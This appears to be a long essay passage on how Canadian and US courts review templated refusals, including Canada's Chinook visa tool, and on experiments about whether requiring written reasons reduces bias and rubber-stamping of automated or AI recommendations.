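A US lender can lawfully refuse a car loan without anyone reading the file, so a court checking its letter has no reason to ask whether anyone did. Courts can get closer to that question when Canada refuses a visa, because an officer has to decide the application and record reasons, and a judge can set the refusal aside if those reasons don't deal with what the applicant submitted. Americans who claim disability benefits have a similar remedy. Officials in both systems rely heavily on standard text, so judges have had to work out what they can infer from a stock sentence about how the official handled the case.

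### How Chinook produces a refusal

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) introduced a tool called Chinook in March 2018. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, Chinook is built in Microsoft Excel and displays information from the department's case database on one screen. Officers previously had to switch between several screens, which loaded slowly in offices with poor internet connections. Applications also rose between 2011 and 2019, by 109 per cent for visitor visas, 147 per cent for work permits and 222 per cent for study permits, according to an affidavit described in Best Lawyers' *In "Chinook" immigration system, profiling is encouraged*.

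One part of Chinook sorts applicants' details, such as age and marital status, into columns. Another offers ready-made reasons for refusal. The officer selects the grounds, Chinook fills in the matching text, and the officer customises it "as needed", according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee. The text then goes into the case database as the officer's notes, which are legally part of the reasons. The applicant receives a letter listing the grounds and has to ask for the notes separately.

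IRCC says that an officer always makes the decision, that officers review everything an applicant sends, and that Chinook neither recommends outcomes nor uses artificial intelligence. Lawyers have been less sure. *Chinook and Canadian Immigration*, from the lawyers' association CILA, points out that officers can pull up many applications at once and generate notes for them. According to openparliament.ca, one lawyer told Parliament of a suspicion that officers were processing applications in bulk without reading the files.

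The department's figures don't show whether officers spend less time reading each file. A sample study in December 2020 found that Chinook made overseas offices 18 to 30 per cent more efficient, and IRCC says that some offices process up to 35 per cent more applications with it. If staff hours stay the same, a 35 per cent increase in output means about 26 per cent less time per file. Officers may have saved all of that time by not waiting for screens to load, which is the benefit IRCC emphasises. But the 2022 briefing also lists "shorter review time per application" among the gains, which could mean less waiting or less reading.

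### What a judge may check

The Supreme Court of Canada set out the current approach to reviewing officials' decisions in *Vavilov* (2019), which the Federal Court quotes at length in *Haghshenas v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). A judge normally considers whether a decision was reasonable, not whether the judge would have made it. The reasons must lead logically from the evidence and the law to the result, and the judge must be satisfied that the reasoning "adds up". The applicant has to prove that it doesn't, and a minor flaw isn't enough. The judge may reweigh the evidence only in unusual circumstances.

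Judges allow visa officers to give short reasons, accepting that officers face a "deluge" of applications and that an unsuccessful applicant can usually apply again. The reasons must still respond to the core of what the applicant said.

Judges also presume that an officer considered all the evidence, even if the notes mention little of it. An applicant can overcome this presumption by pointing to important evidence that the notes omit, especially if it contradicts the officer's conclusion. The written reasons are therefore the main evidence of whether the officer engaged with the file. A Canadian judge compares those reasons with the applicant's documents, whereas US credit law requires a lender's stated reasons to match its actual basis for refusing.

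### Stock wording that survived

Abigail Ocran, a 28-year-old from Ghana, wanted to take a two-year business diploma in Calgary, and her uncle there had agreed to pay for it. In December 2020 an officer in Shanghai refused her a study permit. The notes described her as "single, mobile" and without dependants, and her study plan as unreasonable given her career and education.

In *Ocran v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022), Justice Little of the Federal Court upheld the refusal despite finding two faults in it. The officer had listed facts about Ocran's career without explaining why they made the study plan unreasonable. The officer had also counted her lack of foreign travel against her, although the notes suggested it was neutral. The judge considered neither fault serious enough to overturn the decision, partly because a visa officer's duty to give reasons "is not onerous".

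The officer's sentence about money better illustrates how a court can accept a vague reason. The officer wrote that the documents did not show that funds "would be sufficient or available", but named no amount. Justice Little did the sums himself, estimating the cost of both years at about $58,000 and comparing this with the uncle's $25,000 in cash and $90,000 in a less accessible investment account. He concluded that the officer could reasonably have found the money insufficient.

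Christian (2022) objects in *Canada Study Permit Litigation* that IRCC's guidelines require students to prove only that they have enough money for the first year and will probably have funding later. Ocran had budgeted about $27,000 for that year. Nobody knows whether the officer was considering one year or two. If the officer had written "she needs $58,000" in the notes, Ocran could have cited the guidelines in response. The vaguer sentence was easier to defend, as Schauer's argument about commitment would predict.

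Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, lost for a different reason. He had applied for a work permit to start a lift installation business, and the officer's notes addressed the specifics of his plan. The officer objected that the plan forecast profits of more than $540,000 in the first year without evidence of a single client, and that it budgeted for an office but not for a warehouse. Justice Brown found these criticisms reasonable. The notes show that a person or software had processed the business plan in detail.

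The officer's notes were specific to Haghshenas but left out the most important step in the reasoning. The officer refused the permit because Haghshenas might not leave Canada when it expired, but never explained in the notes why a man with an over-optimistic business plan would overstay.

### Stock wording that failed

In *Safarian v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Grammond gave the clearest account of when templates are acceptable. Boilerplate "is not in itself objectionable", he wrote, but the court must be satisfied that the officer considered the facts of the case. A sentence that was reasonable in one case may be unreasonable in another. The officer had doubted an engineer's plan to take an MBA because his first degree was in another field and he already had a job. The judge called these reasons "devoid of logic", since people often take an MBA in those circumstances.

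Five days later he set aside another refusal in *Khosravi v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Kimia Khosravi had left engineering to become a tour guide and wanted to study hotel management so she could open a resort on family land in northern Iran. The officer used three stock sentences to dismiss the course as beneath her existing qualifications, redundant and too expensive. The judge thought the officer had picked out a few facts, ticked the matching boxes and missed the point of her application. He said explaining why the course was redundant might have taken one sentence.

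The court applied much the same approach in three visitor visa cases, *Ilyas v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), *Farajollahi v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2026) and *Barikder v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2026).

| Case | What the officer's notes said | Evidence in the file | What the judge found missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ilyas* | His business purpose was "insufficiently substantiated" | A letter about the educational institution he managed in Pakistan, and financial documents | Any explanation of why this wasn't enough |
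| *Farajollahi* | He had no significant family ties outside Canada | Parents living next door to him in Tehran, a sister in the same city, and three earlier family visits to Canada from which he had returned | Any explanation of why his sister in Toronto counted for more |
| *Barikder* | Her finances were insufficient for the trip | Her own bank statement, and her father's promise to pay, with his pay stubs and bank records | Any sign that the officer had considered her father's finances |

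The notes on three refused Canadian visa applicants all say that the visit was "not consistent with a temporary stay given the details provided". The applicants were Peyman Farajollahi, a plastic surgeon with his own clinic in Tehran; his fifth-grade daughter, who had applied separately and received identical reasons; and Glory Barikder, who wanted to spend three weeks helping her father recover from a car accident. The Federal Court had already found in an earlier case, *Shaikh* (2024), that this sentence showed no engagement with a student's application.

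The notes in Barikder's case mixed stock and specific text. One sentence referred to the finances of the applicant "(and any accompanying family member(s), if applicable)", which nobody had adapted to her case. But the officer had also noticed a large, recent and unexplained deposit in her account. The judge accepted that criticism but still set the refusal aside because her father had promised to pay. The officer had evidently looked at one part of the file, but the reasons failed on another. A specific detail in a refusal therefore shows that someone considered that detail, but not that they considered the rest of the file.

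Judges have also become stricter about letting lawyers repair thin reasons. In *Ilyas*, the government's lawyer suggested that the officer might have wanted an itinerary or other documents about the planned meetings. Justice Thorne agreed that this could have been a valid reason if the officer had given it. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* reports a similar result in *Bista* (2026). These rulings are hard to reconcile with *Ocran*, where the judge worked out a calculation that the officer had not written down. Judges must read reasons alongside the file, which leaves them room to take either approach, and Christian notes that one Federal Court judge's ruling doesn't bind another.

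### Why judges leave the tool alone

None of these applicants won by attacking Chinook. In *Ocran*, IRCC filed an affidavit about the tool and asked the court to decide whether its case records were incomplete without the Chinook spreadsheets, which it doesn't keep. Justice Little declined because Ocran had not raised the issue. Christian writes that the judicial approval IRCC wanted "never came". In its 2022 briefing, IRCC nevertheless cites the ruling as support for its view that refusals prepared with Chinook are as defensible as any others, while conceding that Ocran had not challenged the tool.

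Haghshenas did challenge it. Justice Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled material for the decision, although IRCC doesn't describe Chinook that way. He held that the use of AI was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision, and wrote that to hold otherwise would "elevate process over substance". Karas and Asadi (2026) report in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that the applicant in *Raja* (2023) failed because he had no evidence that the tool had made the officer overlook anything. Justice Grammond was more cautious in *Khosravi*. He didn't know whether Chinook had caused the officer's mistakes, but warned that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

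The fullest examination came in *Mehrara v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara's lawyers submitted 1,105 pages from an immigration lawyer who researches the tool, and they cross-examined the officer. They wanted three kinds of material:

- the officer's working notes, which a user manual compares to a "post-it note";
- any risk indicators, which are warnings about trends that IRCC has detected;
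- the spreadsheet itself.

Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had ignored a detailed study plan, but he found that IRCC did not have to produce any of this material. Mehrara's file had no risk indicators, and the spreadsheet mostly repeated information available elsewhere. He considered the officer's passing thoughts "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all", since a judge reviews the final reasons. He also gave no weight to the lawyers' estimate of how long the officer had spent on the file, because it rested on untested assumptions that the government disputed.

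But he warned that IRCC's daily deletion of everything the tool generates "may not reflect best practice", particularly where an application has been flagged as a risk. This understates the problem, because an applicant must show that Chinook affected her case, and the department deletes the material that might show it. Imran Ilyas relied instead on the timestamps in his file. Three entries all read 4:47:48 pm, which he argued meant that no human had been involved. The judge found no evidence for this, and identical times could mean that an officer had saved several entries together.

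Canadian judges presume that the officer considered the evidence and leave the applicant to prove otherwise from a few sentences of notes. The Amsterdam appeal court did almost the opposite when it made Uber prove what its reviewers had done. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that people who want to know how automated tools work should try access-to-information requests and changes to the law instead of relying on the courts. Mach (2026), in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*, reports that some immigration lawyers have formed a group to monitor the immigration department's tools.

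### Backward boilerplate in disability cases

In the United States, administrative law judges employed by the Social Security Administration decide disputed disability claims in written decisions. Many of these decisions depend on whether the judge believes what a claimant says about pain. For years, judges used a standard passage when they didn't believe a claimant. In it, the judge accepted that the claimant's condition could cause the symptoms, but wrote that her statements about them "are not credible to the extent they are inconsistent with the above" assessment of her capacity to work.

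The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, had criticised this passage in *Parker v. Astrue* (2010), and Judge Richard Posner returned to it in *Bjornson v. Astrue* (2012). Christine Bjornson had suffered severe back pain since a car accident in 1999, and doctors later found that brain tissue protruded into her spinal canal. She said that in an eight-hour shift she could sit for an hour and a half, stand for an hour and walk for half an hour, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary of *Bjornson v. Astrue*.

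The court objected that the reasoning in the passage is backwards, and explained this again in a later case, available on FindLaw. A judge is supposed to use a claimant's testimony to work out how much she can do. Suppose a claimant testifies that she can sit for an hour and a half, and the judge decides that she can sit for six. A judge using the template rejects her testimony because it conflicts with the six-hour figure, which the testimony should have helped determine. The passage gives no reason for disbelieving her, and could be used for any claimant a judge had decided to disbelieve.

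Bjornson won a new decision, but not because of the wording alone. The judge had also cited no specific evidence against her and had ignored her doctor's opinion that her headaches were essentially untreatable without powerful drugs.

Judges kept using template language after the criticism. According to ISBA, the Seventh Circuit let a refusal stand in *Loveless v. Colvin* although it contained the standard language, because the judge had separately justified disbelieving the claimant. In *Plessinger v. Berryhill* (2018), the judge used a changed version, which called the claimant's complaints "not reasonably consistent with the overall evidence of record". That version avoids the circular reasoning but still doesn't identify any evidence. The Indiana Lawyer reports that the court again called such language "meaningless boilerplate" unless the judge explains the inconsistencies.

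American and Canadian judges have thus ended up with similar rules, but a template weakens a decision more in Canada. A US disability decision usually also discusses the medical evidence, which can make up for a bad standard paragraph. A Canadian visa officer's notes may contain only standard text. In *Ilyas*, the notes were four sentences long, and only one was about the applicant.

### The case for standard wording

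Writing every refusal from scratch would be a poor use of an officer's time, though critics of templates sometimes write as if an officer who cared would do so. When officers spend less time typing, they have more time to read, and applicants get an answer sooner.

Standard wording can also make decisions more consistent. If every officer uses the same sentence for an unexplained deposit, a supervisor can find those cases and check whether officers treat them alike. Officers who write freely may describe the same problem differently or add remarks that have nothing to do with the legal test. A department can also have lawyers and translators check a standard sentence once, and the result will often be clearer than an officer's own wording. But the template in Bjornson was badly drafted, and it went into decision after decision.

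The best argument for templated refusals is that a stock phrase can be true. Ocran, for example, was single and had no dependants. Many applicants fail for the same few reasons, and a person whose bank statement shows too little money gains nothing from having that reason worded individually. The *Fischl* credit case also showed that a vague form letter can follow a proper review.

Judges in both countries accept most of this. They ask only for a sentence or two connecting the standard conclusion to the applicant's main evidence. The argument from speed is weak against such a small requirement, since an officer could type "Her father has offered to pay, but his account shows only $900" in seconds. If it takes much longer, the officer is probably spending the extra time reading the father's bank records, which officers are already supposed to do.

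### Who benefits from the test

Courts test whether the reasons engage with the applicant's own evidence, and this test encourages review better than anything in US credit law. An officer who has to explain why a hotel course is redundant for Khosravi must first find out about the hotel, so the officer has to form the reasons from the file. The usual remedy goes further, because the court sends the application to a different officer for a new decision.

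Judges still see only the text of a refusal, so they can misjudge how carefully the officer read the file. They may overturn a careful officer's refusal because it uses bare stock phrases, or uphold one from an officer who barely looked at the file because the phrases happen to fit. The test also works best for people who submitted detailed evidence, because it is easier to notice when the officer didn't address it. Ocran had said little about her relationships with her family, and the judge counted that against her. Applicants who can afford a lawyer to prepare a thorough application are probably better placed both to get the visa and to challenge a refusal.

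Most refused applicants never reach a judge. They have to obtain the notes, find a Canadian lawyer, often from abroad, and get the court's permission to proceed. Warren Creates' *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (2025), a paper by immigration lawyers, describes frequent boilerplate and a surge in refusals. Boilerplate may still save a department enough time to justify occasionally losing in court. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving out case-specific sentences saves five minutes on each of 10,000 refusals, or about 830 hours. If 100 of those applicants sue, the department could spend eight hours of staff time on each lawsuit, or 800 hours in total, and still save time overall.

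Winning can also take so long that the visa loses its purpose. The officer refused Barikder in November 2024, and the court ruled in April 2026, nearly 17 months later. She had applied to visit her father for three weeks while he was recovering from an accident, and the ruling entitled her to another decision on that application.

A new officer who reconsiders an application may refuse it again. Vania Safaie, an Iranian girl who wanted to study in Canada, went to court over a refusal and dropped the case when IRCC agreed to reconsider. A second officer also refused her. According to Law360's *IRCC officer failed to come to grips with Iranian girl's application*, she sued again, and in November 2024, when she was 17, a judge ordered an expedited third decision.

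Safaie won in court because the second officer's reasons were inadequate. If that officer had still refused her but added a few sensible sentences about her evidence, the judge would probably have upheld the refusal. Those sentences might have come from an honest second look at her file, from an officer who had already decided to refuse and knew what the court wanted to see, or from a language model that had summarised her study plan.

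## Experiments on people who must justify their decisions

A court that sends a visa refusal back for better reasons can't tell whether writing them will change the next officer's mind. Experimenters can test for this effect by giving many people the same case and varying when, or whether, each person has to justify the decision. Most participants so far were judges, pilots or students, so the results are weaker evidence about a loan officer reviewing a screen full of proposed refusals.

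### Reasons before the verdict

Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, gave Chinese judges an invented case in which a poor man hit another man with his motorcycle while rushing his wife, who was about to give birth, to hospital. The injured man spent 56 days in hospital and lost a large amount of income. The law made the driver liable for all of these losses, which were more than he could easily afford, so sympathy for him gave the judges a reason to award less.

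All the judges had to give both a verdict and written reasons, on separate web pages. Of the 44 who gave the verdict first, 32 per cent ordered full compensation. Of the 37 who wrote their reasons first, 65 per cent did. The average award was about a third higher among the judges who wrote their reasons first, at 183,490 yuan compared with 138,402.

Since both groups wrote reasons, the order must have made the difference. This is the best evidence so far for Schauer's remark that some judgments "will not write", and for the formation link, which requires someone to work out the reasons while the outcome is still open. The judges who wrote first also reported less confidence in their decisions, at 56 per cent compared with 69 per cent for those who decided first. Liu suspects that those who decided first had convinced themselves their verdicts were right by the time they explained them.

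The comparison may overstate how large the effect would be in an office. A judge who went straight to the verdict page may not have expected to explain the verdict, whereas a loan officer knows that a letter explaining the decision has to follow.

Writing first also made the judges stricter, which was bad for the driver. Katz and Zamir studied the same conflict between legal rules and fairness, and Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*, a research summary, reports that judges who had to write justifications leaned further towards formal rules. An officer who has to write might therefore be less willing to make an exception for the car loan applicant. It is easier to write "eight months in a job is below our minimum" than to argue that her house move explains the credit applications. If the lender's rule is the software's cutoff, an officer who follows rules more closely will agree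 with the software more often.

### Ignoring what shouldn't count

Later in 2016, Liu tested whether writing reasons helps judges disregard a legally irrelevant fact. In the case the judges read, three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them, hit the motorcycle and killed one of them. The 145 judges decided whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or had gone too far and committed manslaughter. Half also read that she was an official and that the stolen money came from a bribe, which another court would deal with separately.

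Liu then varied what the judges did before deciding. Some decided straight away, some wrote their reasons, and some had to wait a minute before the decision page opened.

| Before deciding, the judges | Average sentence without the bribe | Average sentence with the bribe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing further | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
| Wrote reasons | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
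| Waited one minute | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

Writing reasons removed about three-quarters of the extra punishment for the bribe. But each group had only about two dozen judges, and the reduction was statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. Liu also tested the effect of a previous offence, which Chinese law does treat as relevant. Writing reasons did not shrink that effect on sentences, so it seems to have made the judges more selective and not just milder.

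The one-minute wait worked as well as writing did. Liu takes this as a sign that writing helps because it makes people stop and think. If so, a lender could get much of the benefit by freezing the "approve" button for a minute. Samaha would presumably doubt this, having listed waiting periods among the easy measures that do little against rubber-stamping. The experiment can't settle the question because its judges had one short case and nothing else to do, while a loan officer with sixty cases in a queue could spend the minute answering email.

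### Reasons after the verdict, and reasons by someone else

People who explain a decision they have already made can give respectable reasons that leave out what influenced them. Liu describes an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which judges were more likely to convict a defendant who had shown no sympathy for his victim, although this was legally irrelevant. The judges wrote their reasons after the verdict and could no longer change it. In those reasons they discussed precedent and policy, and none of them mentioned the defendant's attitude.

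*Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports experiments in which serving Chinese judges let facts outside the law influence their decisions and then used a range of legal techniques to rationalise them. This is a problem for Canadian judges who review visa refusals, because a skilled officer can write reasons that pass the judges' test but had nothing to do with the refusal.

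*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), the published article on the bias experiments, adds a study in which judges delegated the writing of their reasons, much as some judges leave their opinions to law clerks. Delegation reinforced the judges' biases. This may be because a judge who expects someone else to find the justification never discovers how hard it is to find.

Of all these results, this one comes closest to the case of the officer whose software drafts the letter. But Liu's judges had their own feelings about a defendant and left it to someone else to defend the verdict, whereas the officer may have no feelings about the applicant and gets both the verdict and its defence from the software. The danger is that she will defer to the software, and a study of delegated bias doesn't measure that. The study does give Colorado's attorney general a reason to worry about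 reviewers who let a language model write their justifications, since writing them seems to be the part of the job that does the most good.

### Answering for the method or for the result

Psychologists use a wider term, accountability, for the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings or actions to others. Having to write down a reason is one form of it. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large literature to examine when accountability weakens people's biases, when it has no effect and when it strengthens them. More accountability therefore may not lead to better decisions.

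The effects of accountability depend largely on what people must answer for. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) were among the psychologists who separated accountability for the process of a decision from accountability for its outcome. A bank can hold a loan officer accountable for how many of her borrowers default, which is an outcome, or for how she assessed their applications, which is a process. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* summarizes earlier research as showing that outcome accountability usually has harmful side effects, while process accountability can improve performance in a range of tasks.

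That paper's own experiments, though, found no benefit from making people justify their process. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) offers a possible reason why results vary. In three studies, people made judgments from several pieces of information. When each piece counted separately, people accountable for their process did better than those accountable for their outcomes. When the meaning of one piece depended on another, they did not have this advantage. Having to explain their process seems to have helped people work out how much each fact counted, which is not enough when the facts interact.

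This is discouraging for human review of credit scores. A scorecard already adds up separate factors without getting tired or distracted. A lender needs a person for judgments in which one fact changes the meaning of another. For example, the car loan applicant's recent credit applications look like a warning until the officer connects them with a house move. Process accountability offered no clear advantage for judgments of this kind.

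It may also matter whether the audience seems real. In another of the 2016 experiments, Liu told some judges that law students in Beijing would discuss their decisions and reasoning anonymously. The 52 judges decided much the same way whether or not they were told this. Liu thinks the prospect may have been too mild to affect them. An officer who knows that few applicants complain may find the prospect of scrutiny just as mild.

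### Pilots and automated warnings

Researchers who study cockpits use the term "automation bias" for the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence. An officer who clicks to approve a machine's recommendation without checking it shows the same bias. It leads people to miss problems because the machine didn't flag them, or to follow the machine's advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

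In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated routes that gave them chances to make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers looked at the results afterwards, the pilots who said they felt accountable had checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

That second finding is weak evidence, because conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments without the feeling causing the checking. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported better results from accountability in a series of studies on two groups of people, but it also described people who *perceived* themselves as accountable. A law can make an officer accountable, but whether she feels accountable depends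 more on her manager, her workload and what happened to the last colleague who got a case wrong than on the law.

Other results were more encouraging. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that little research on accountability involves machines. Being accountable for overall performance is also a less specific requirement than writing down a reason for each decision, as a reviewer of software output might have to do.

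### Students who had to defend each click

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that comes much closer to the reviewer's job. Students in a data science course at a US university each wrote a short research proposal, and the language model GPT-4.1 then gave them eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had instructed the model to make four suggestions sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented theory with fictitious references, and another proposed an irrelevant source of data.

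In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. Another 64 did the same but also had to write a brief reason each time, whether they agreed or disagreed.

| | Click only | Click and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

On average, the students who wrote reasons accepted 1.6 of the four flawed suggestions, compared with 2.6 for those who didn't. They accepted the sound suggestions about as often as the others did, so they hadn't become suspicious of everything. Fewer of them accepted all eight suggestions, but that difference was less certain statistically.

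Requiring extra clicks made little difference by itself. In a third group, people could accept all eight suggestions at once, as commercial writing tools often allow, and 32 per cent did so. Among those who had to accept each suggestion separately, 31 per cent accepted all eight. Making loan officers tick a box beside each reason in a draft refusal, to confirm that they have considered it, would probably achieve little either.

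The reasons were often poor. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most commonly gave vague approval such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others repeated the benefits stated in the model's output. Some who rejected flawed suggestions wrote "Not really necessary" every time, in effect using it as a standard reason code. The students who wrote reasons and still accepted everything took about two minutes over all eight suggestions, or 15 seconds for each decision and its justification. The others who wrote reasons typically took nearly five minutes.

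Some students also made the right decision for the wrong reason. Among those who rejected the invented theory, 24 objected that it contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 students mentioned that the theory might be false. An auditor who looked only at the decisions would have marked all of them correct. Tao and colleagues worry that written reasons mostly help people who already know enough to spot a mistake. A reviewer who doesn't understand how a credit model treats a missing bank account can write a thoughtful paragraph about it and still miss the error.

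Tao and colleagues can't tell whether the students did better because they had to find reasons or because they spent longer on the task. Liu's one-minute wait suggests that time alone may explain part of the effect. The students may also have taken the demand for reasons as a hint that something was wrong, although a general warning should have made them reject more of the sound suggestions as well.

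A loan officer's work differs from this exercise in ways that could push the result in either direction. The students judged changes to their own writing in an ungraded task, and they saw far more bad advice than a decent model would give. An officer who finds one mistake in every hundred proposals has much less reason to keep looking, and by the eightieth file she may be writing "not really necessary" every time. But she is doing a paid job, and someone may eventually read her reasons.

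### When only disagreement needs a reason

Tao and colleagues asked participants for a reason whether they followed the recommendation or departed from it. Many organisations ask for a reason only when a person departs from the recommendation. Similarly, under Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, only referees who disagreed with the software would face extra work.

Suppose an officer needs ten seconds to agree with a proposed refusal and five minutes to justify disagreeing. If she has sixty in her queue, she can finish in ten minutes by agreeing with all of them, but she needs more than an hour if she disagrees with twelve. The duty to give reasons then penalizes disagreement, and the extra work falls on the officers who open the files.

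Kentucky's bail system had this asymmetry. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used about 131,000 cases to study how judges there responded. Soon after an arrest, a court employee described the case to a judge by phone. The judge set bail within a few minutes, without seeing the defendant. The employee could also tell the judge whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the employee had to report this rating, and a new law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

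A judge who wanted to demand money from a low-risk defendant had to give a reason. In practice, according to Albright, this meant saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the employee on the phone. The judge didn't have to write anything, cite evidence or explain why this defendant might flee.

Before the change, judges released 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The new law raised this share by about 15 percentage points, while little changed for high-risk defendants. Part of the increase may have come from judges who had ignored the risk ratings and now had to hear them. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself made release without money bail 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. The rate also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent, for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors,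 even though judges learned almost nothing new from their ratings.

So a recommendation can change decisions without adding any information. The evidence can't show whether the duty to give reasons caused this, because the duty and the recommendation began on the same day and applied to the same defendants. Albright favours a different explanation: a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if the defendant commits another crime. In a more recent abstract, Albright refers more broadly to "the cost of certain decisions", which is compatible with both explanations.

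Having to say two words was not much of an obstacle for judges. A policy brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations, and that the reform had little or no effect on how many people went to jail. The number jailed could have stayed about the same even if judges demanded money less often, because some defendants could have paid.

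Blame probably matters more than effort. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article about Albright's research, points out that lenders' and bail judges' mistakes show only when they are lenient. A default is visible, but nobody can see that a refused applicant would have repaid. In Kentucky, the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame when they were lenient. Software that proposes refusing a loan instead pushes the officer toward refusal, as her fear of blame already does. If she overrules it, she has to write and sign a reason and take the blame for any default, whereas if she agrees, she has nothing to write and probably nothing to answer for.

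More outside scrutiny may even make this worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before an election, when bail judges who were standing expected the public to be watching, they became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants barely changed, so following the algorithm more closely did not visibly improve results.

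Legislators still find the asymmetric version attractive because it looks like a light burden that falls only on unusual cases. Kentucky lawmaker Jason Nemes wants judges to explain themselves when they depart from the state's typical recommended sentences, according to WUKY's *Kentucky lawmaker seeking more info on how judges weigh sentencing decisions* (2026). His proposal, which doesn't involve software, aims to stop similar defendants from getting very different sentences in different counties. Making departures more burdensome makes sense for that purpose, but much less for a reviewer whose job is to notice when the standard answer is wrong.

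*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that in the highest-stakes decisions, officials should have to give their own reasons instead of just affirming or rejecting what an AI system proposed. It also recommends auditing officials who approve proposals faster than anyone could read them, or who never disagree. Colorado's August draft likewise requires a reviewer to record a written justification for each review, whether or not the outcome changes. Requiring reasons either way removes the extra burden on disagreeing, but the students' "worth adding" shows how little effort a reason for agreeing can take.

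### Before, after or from a list

Laws that require reasons for decisions rarely say when a person must form those reasons, or whether that person must write them at all. Experimenters have tested some of the possible arrangements much more than others.

| How the reasons arise | An example from the laws above | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes them before deciding | A Colorado reviewer who drafts the justification before confirming or reversing a refusal | Liu tested this on judges, with good results, but without software advice |
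| A person writes them after deciding | A US lender that works out its reasons when the applicant asks for them | Liu's judges followed the law less often this way than when they wrote first |
| A person picks them from a list | A lender's checklist, or the stock grounds in Canada's Chinook | Neither Liu nor Tao and colleagues tested this |
| Someone else drafts them | Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals | Liu tested delegation by judges, which reinforced bias, but not drafts by software |

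The students in Tao and colleagues' study fall between the first two rows, because they saw the software's advice, made a choice and justified it on the same screen. The study doesn't show whether they would have done better if they had written down their own view of the draft before seeing the advice. A lender could require this step by hiding the score until the officer has recorded her own assessment of the file. She could then compare the score with her assessment, but the lender would have to pay for a full reading of every case.

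The lack of evidence about lists of standard reasons is a serious gap, because US lenders and Canadian visa officers both rely on them heavily. A list could help by reminding a loan officer to check something, such as the length of an applicant's credit history. It could also do harm by giving her a respectable phrase for a refusal that she couldn't have defended in her own words. The studies of judges make harm seem more likely, since the benefit appeared when people had to come up with the reasons themselves, but that is an inference from a different task.

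A lender could test directly whether the way officers give reasons affects how many errors they catch. It would take old applications whose outcomes it knows, attach proposed decisions, some of them wrong, and randomly assign officers to write reasons, pick them from a list or approve drafted ones. It would then count how many wrong proposals each group caught. Wrong proposals would have to be realistically rare, and the groups would need to be much larger than the two dozen judges that left Liu's result uncertain.
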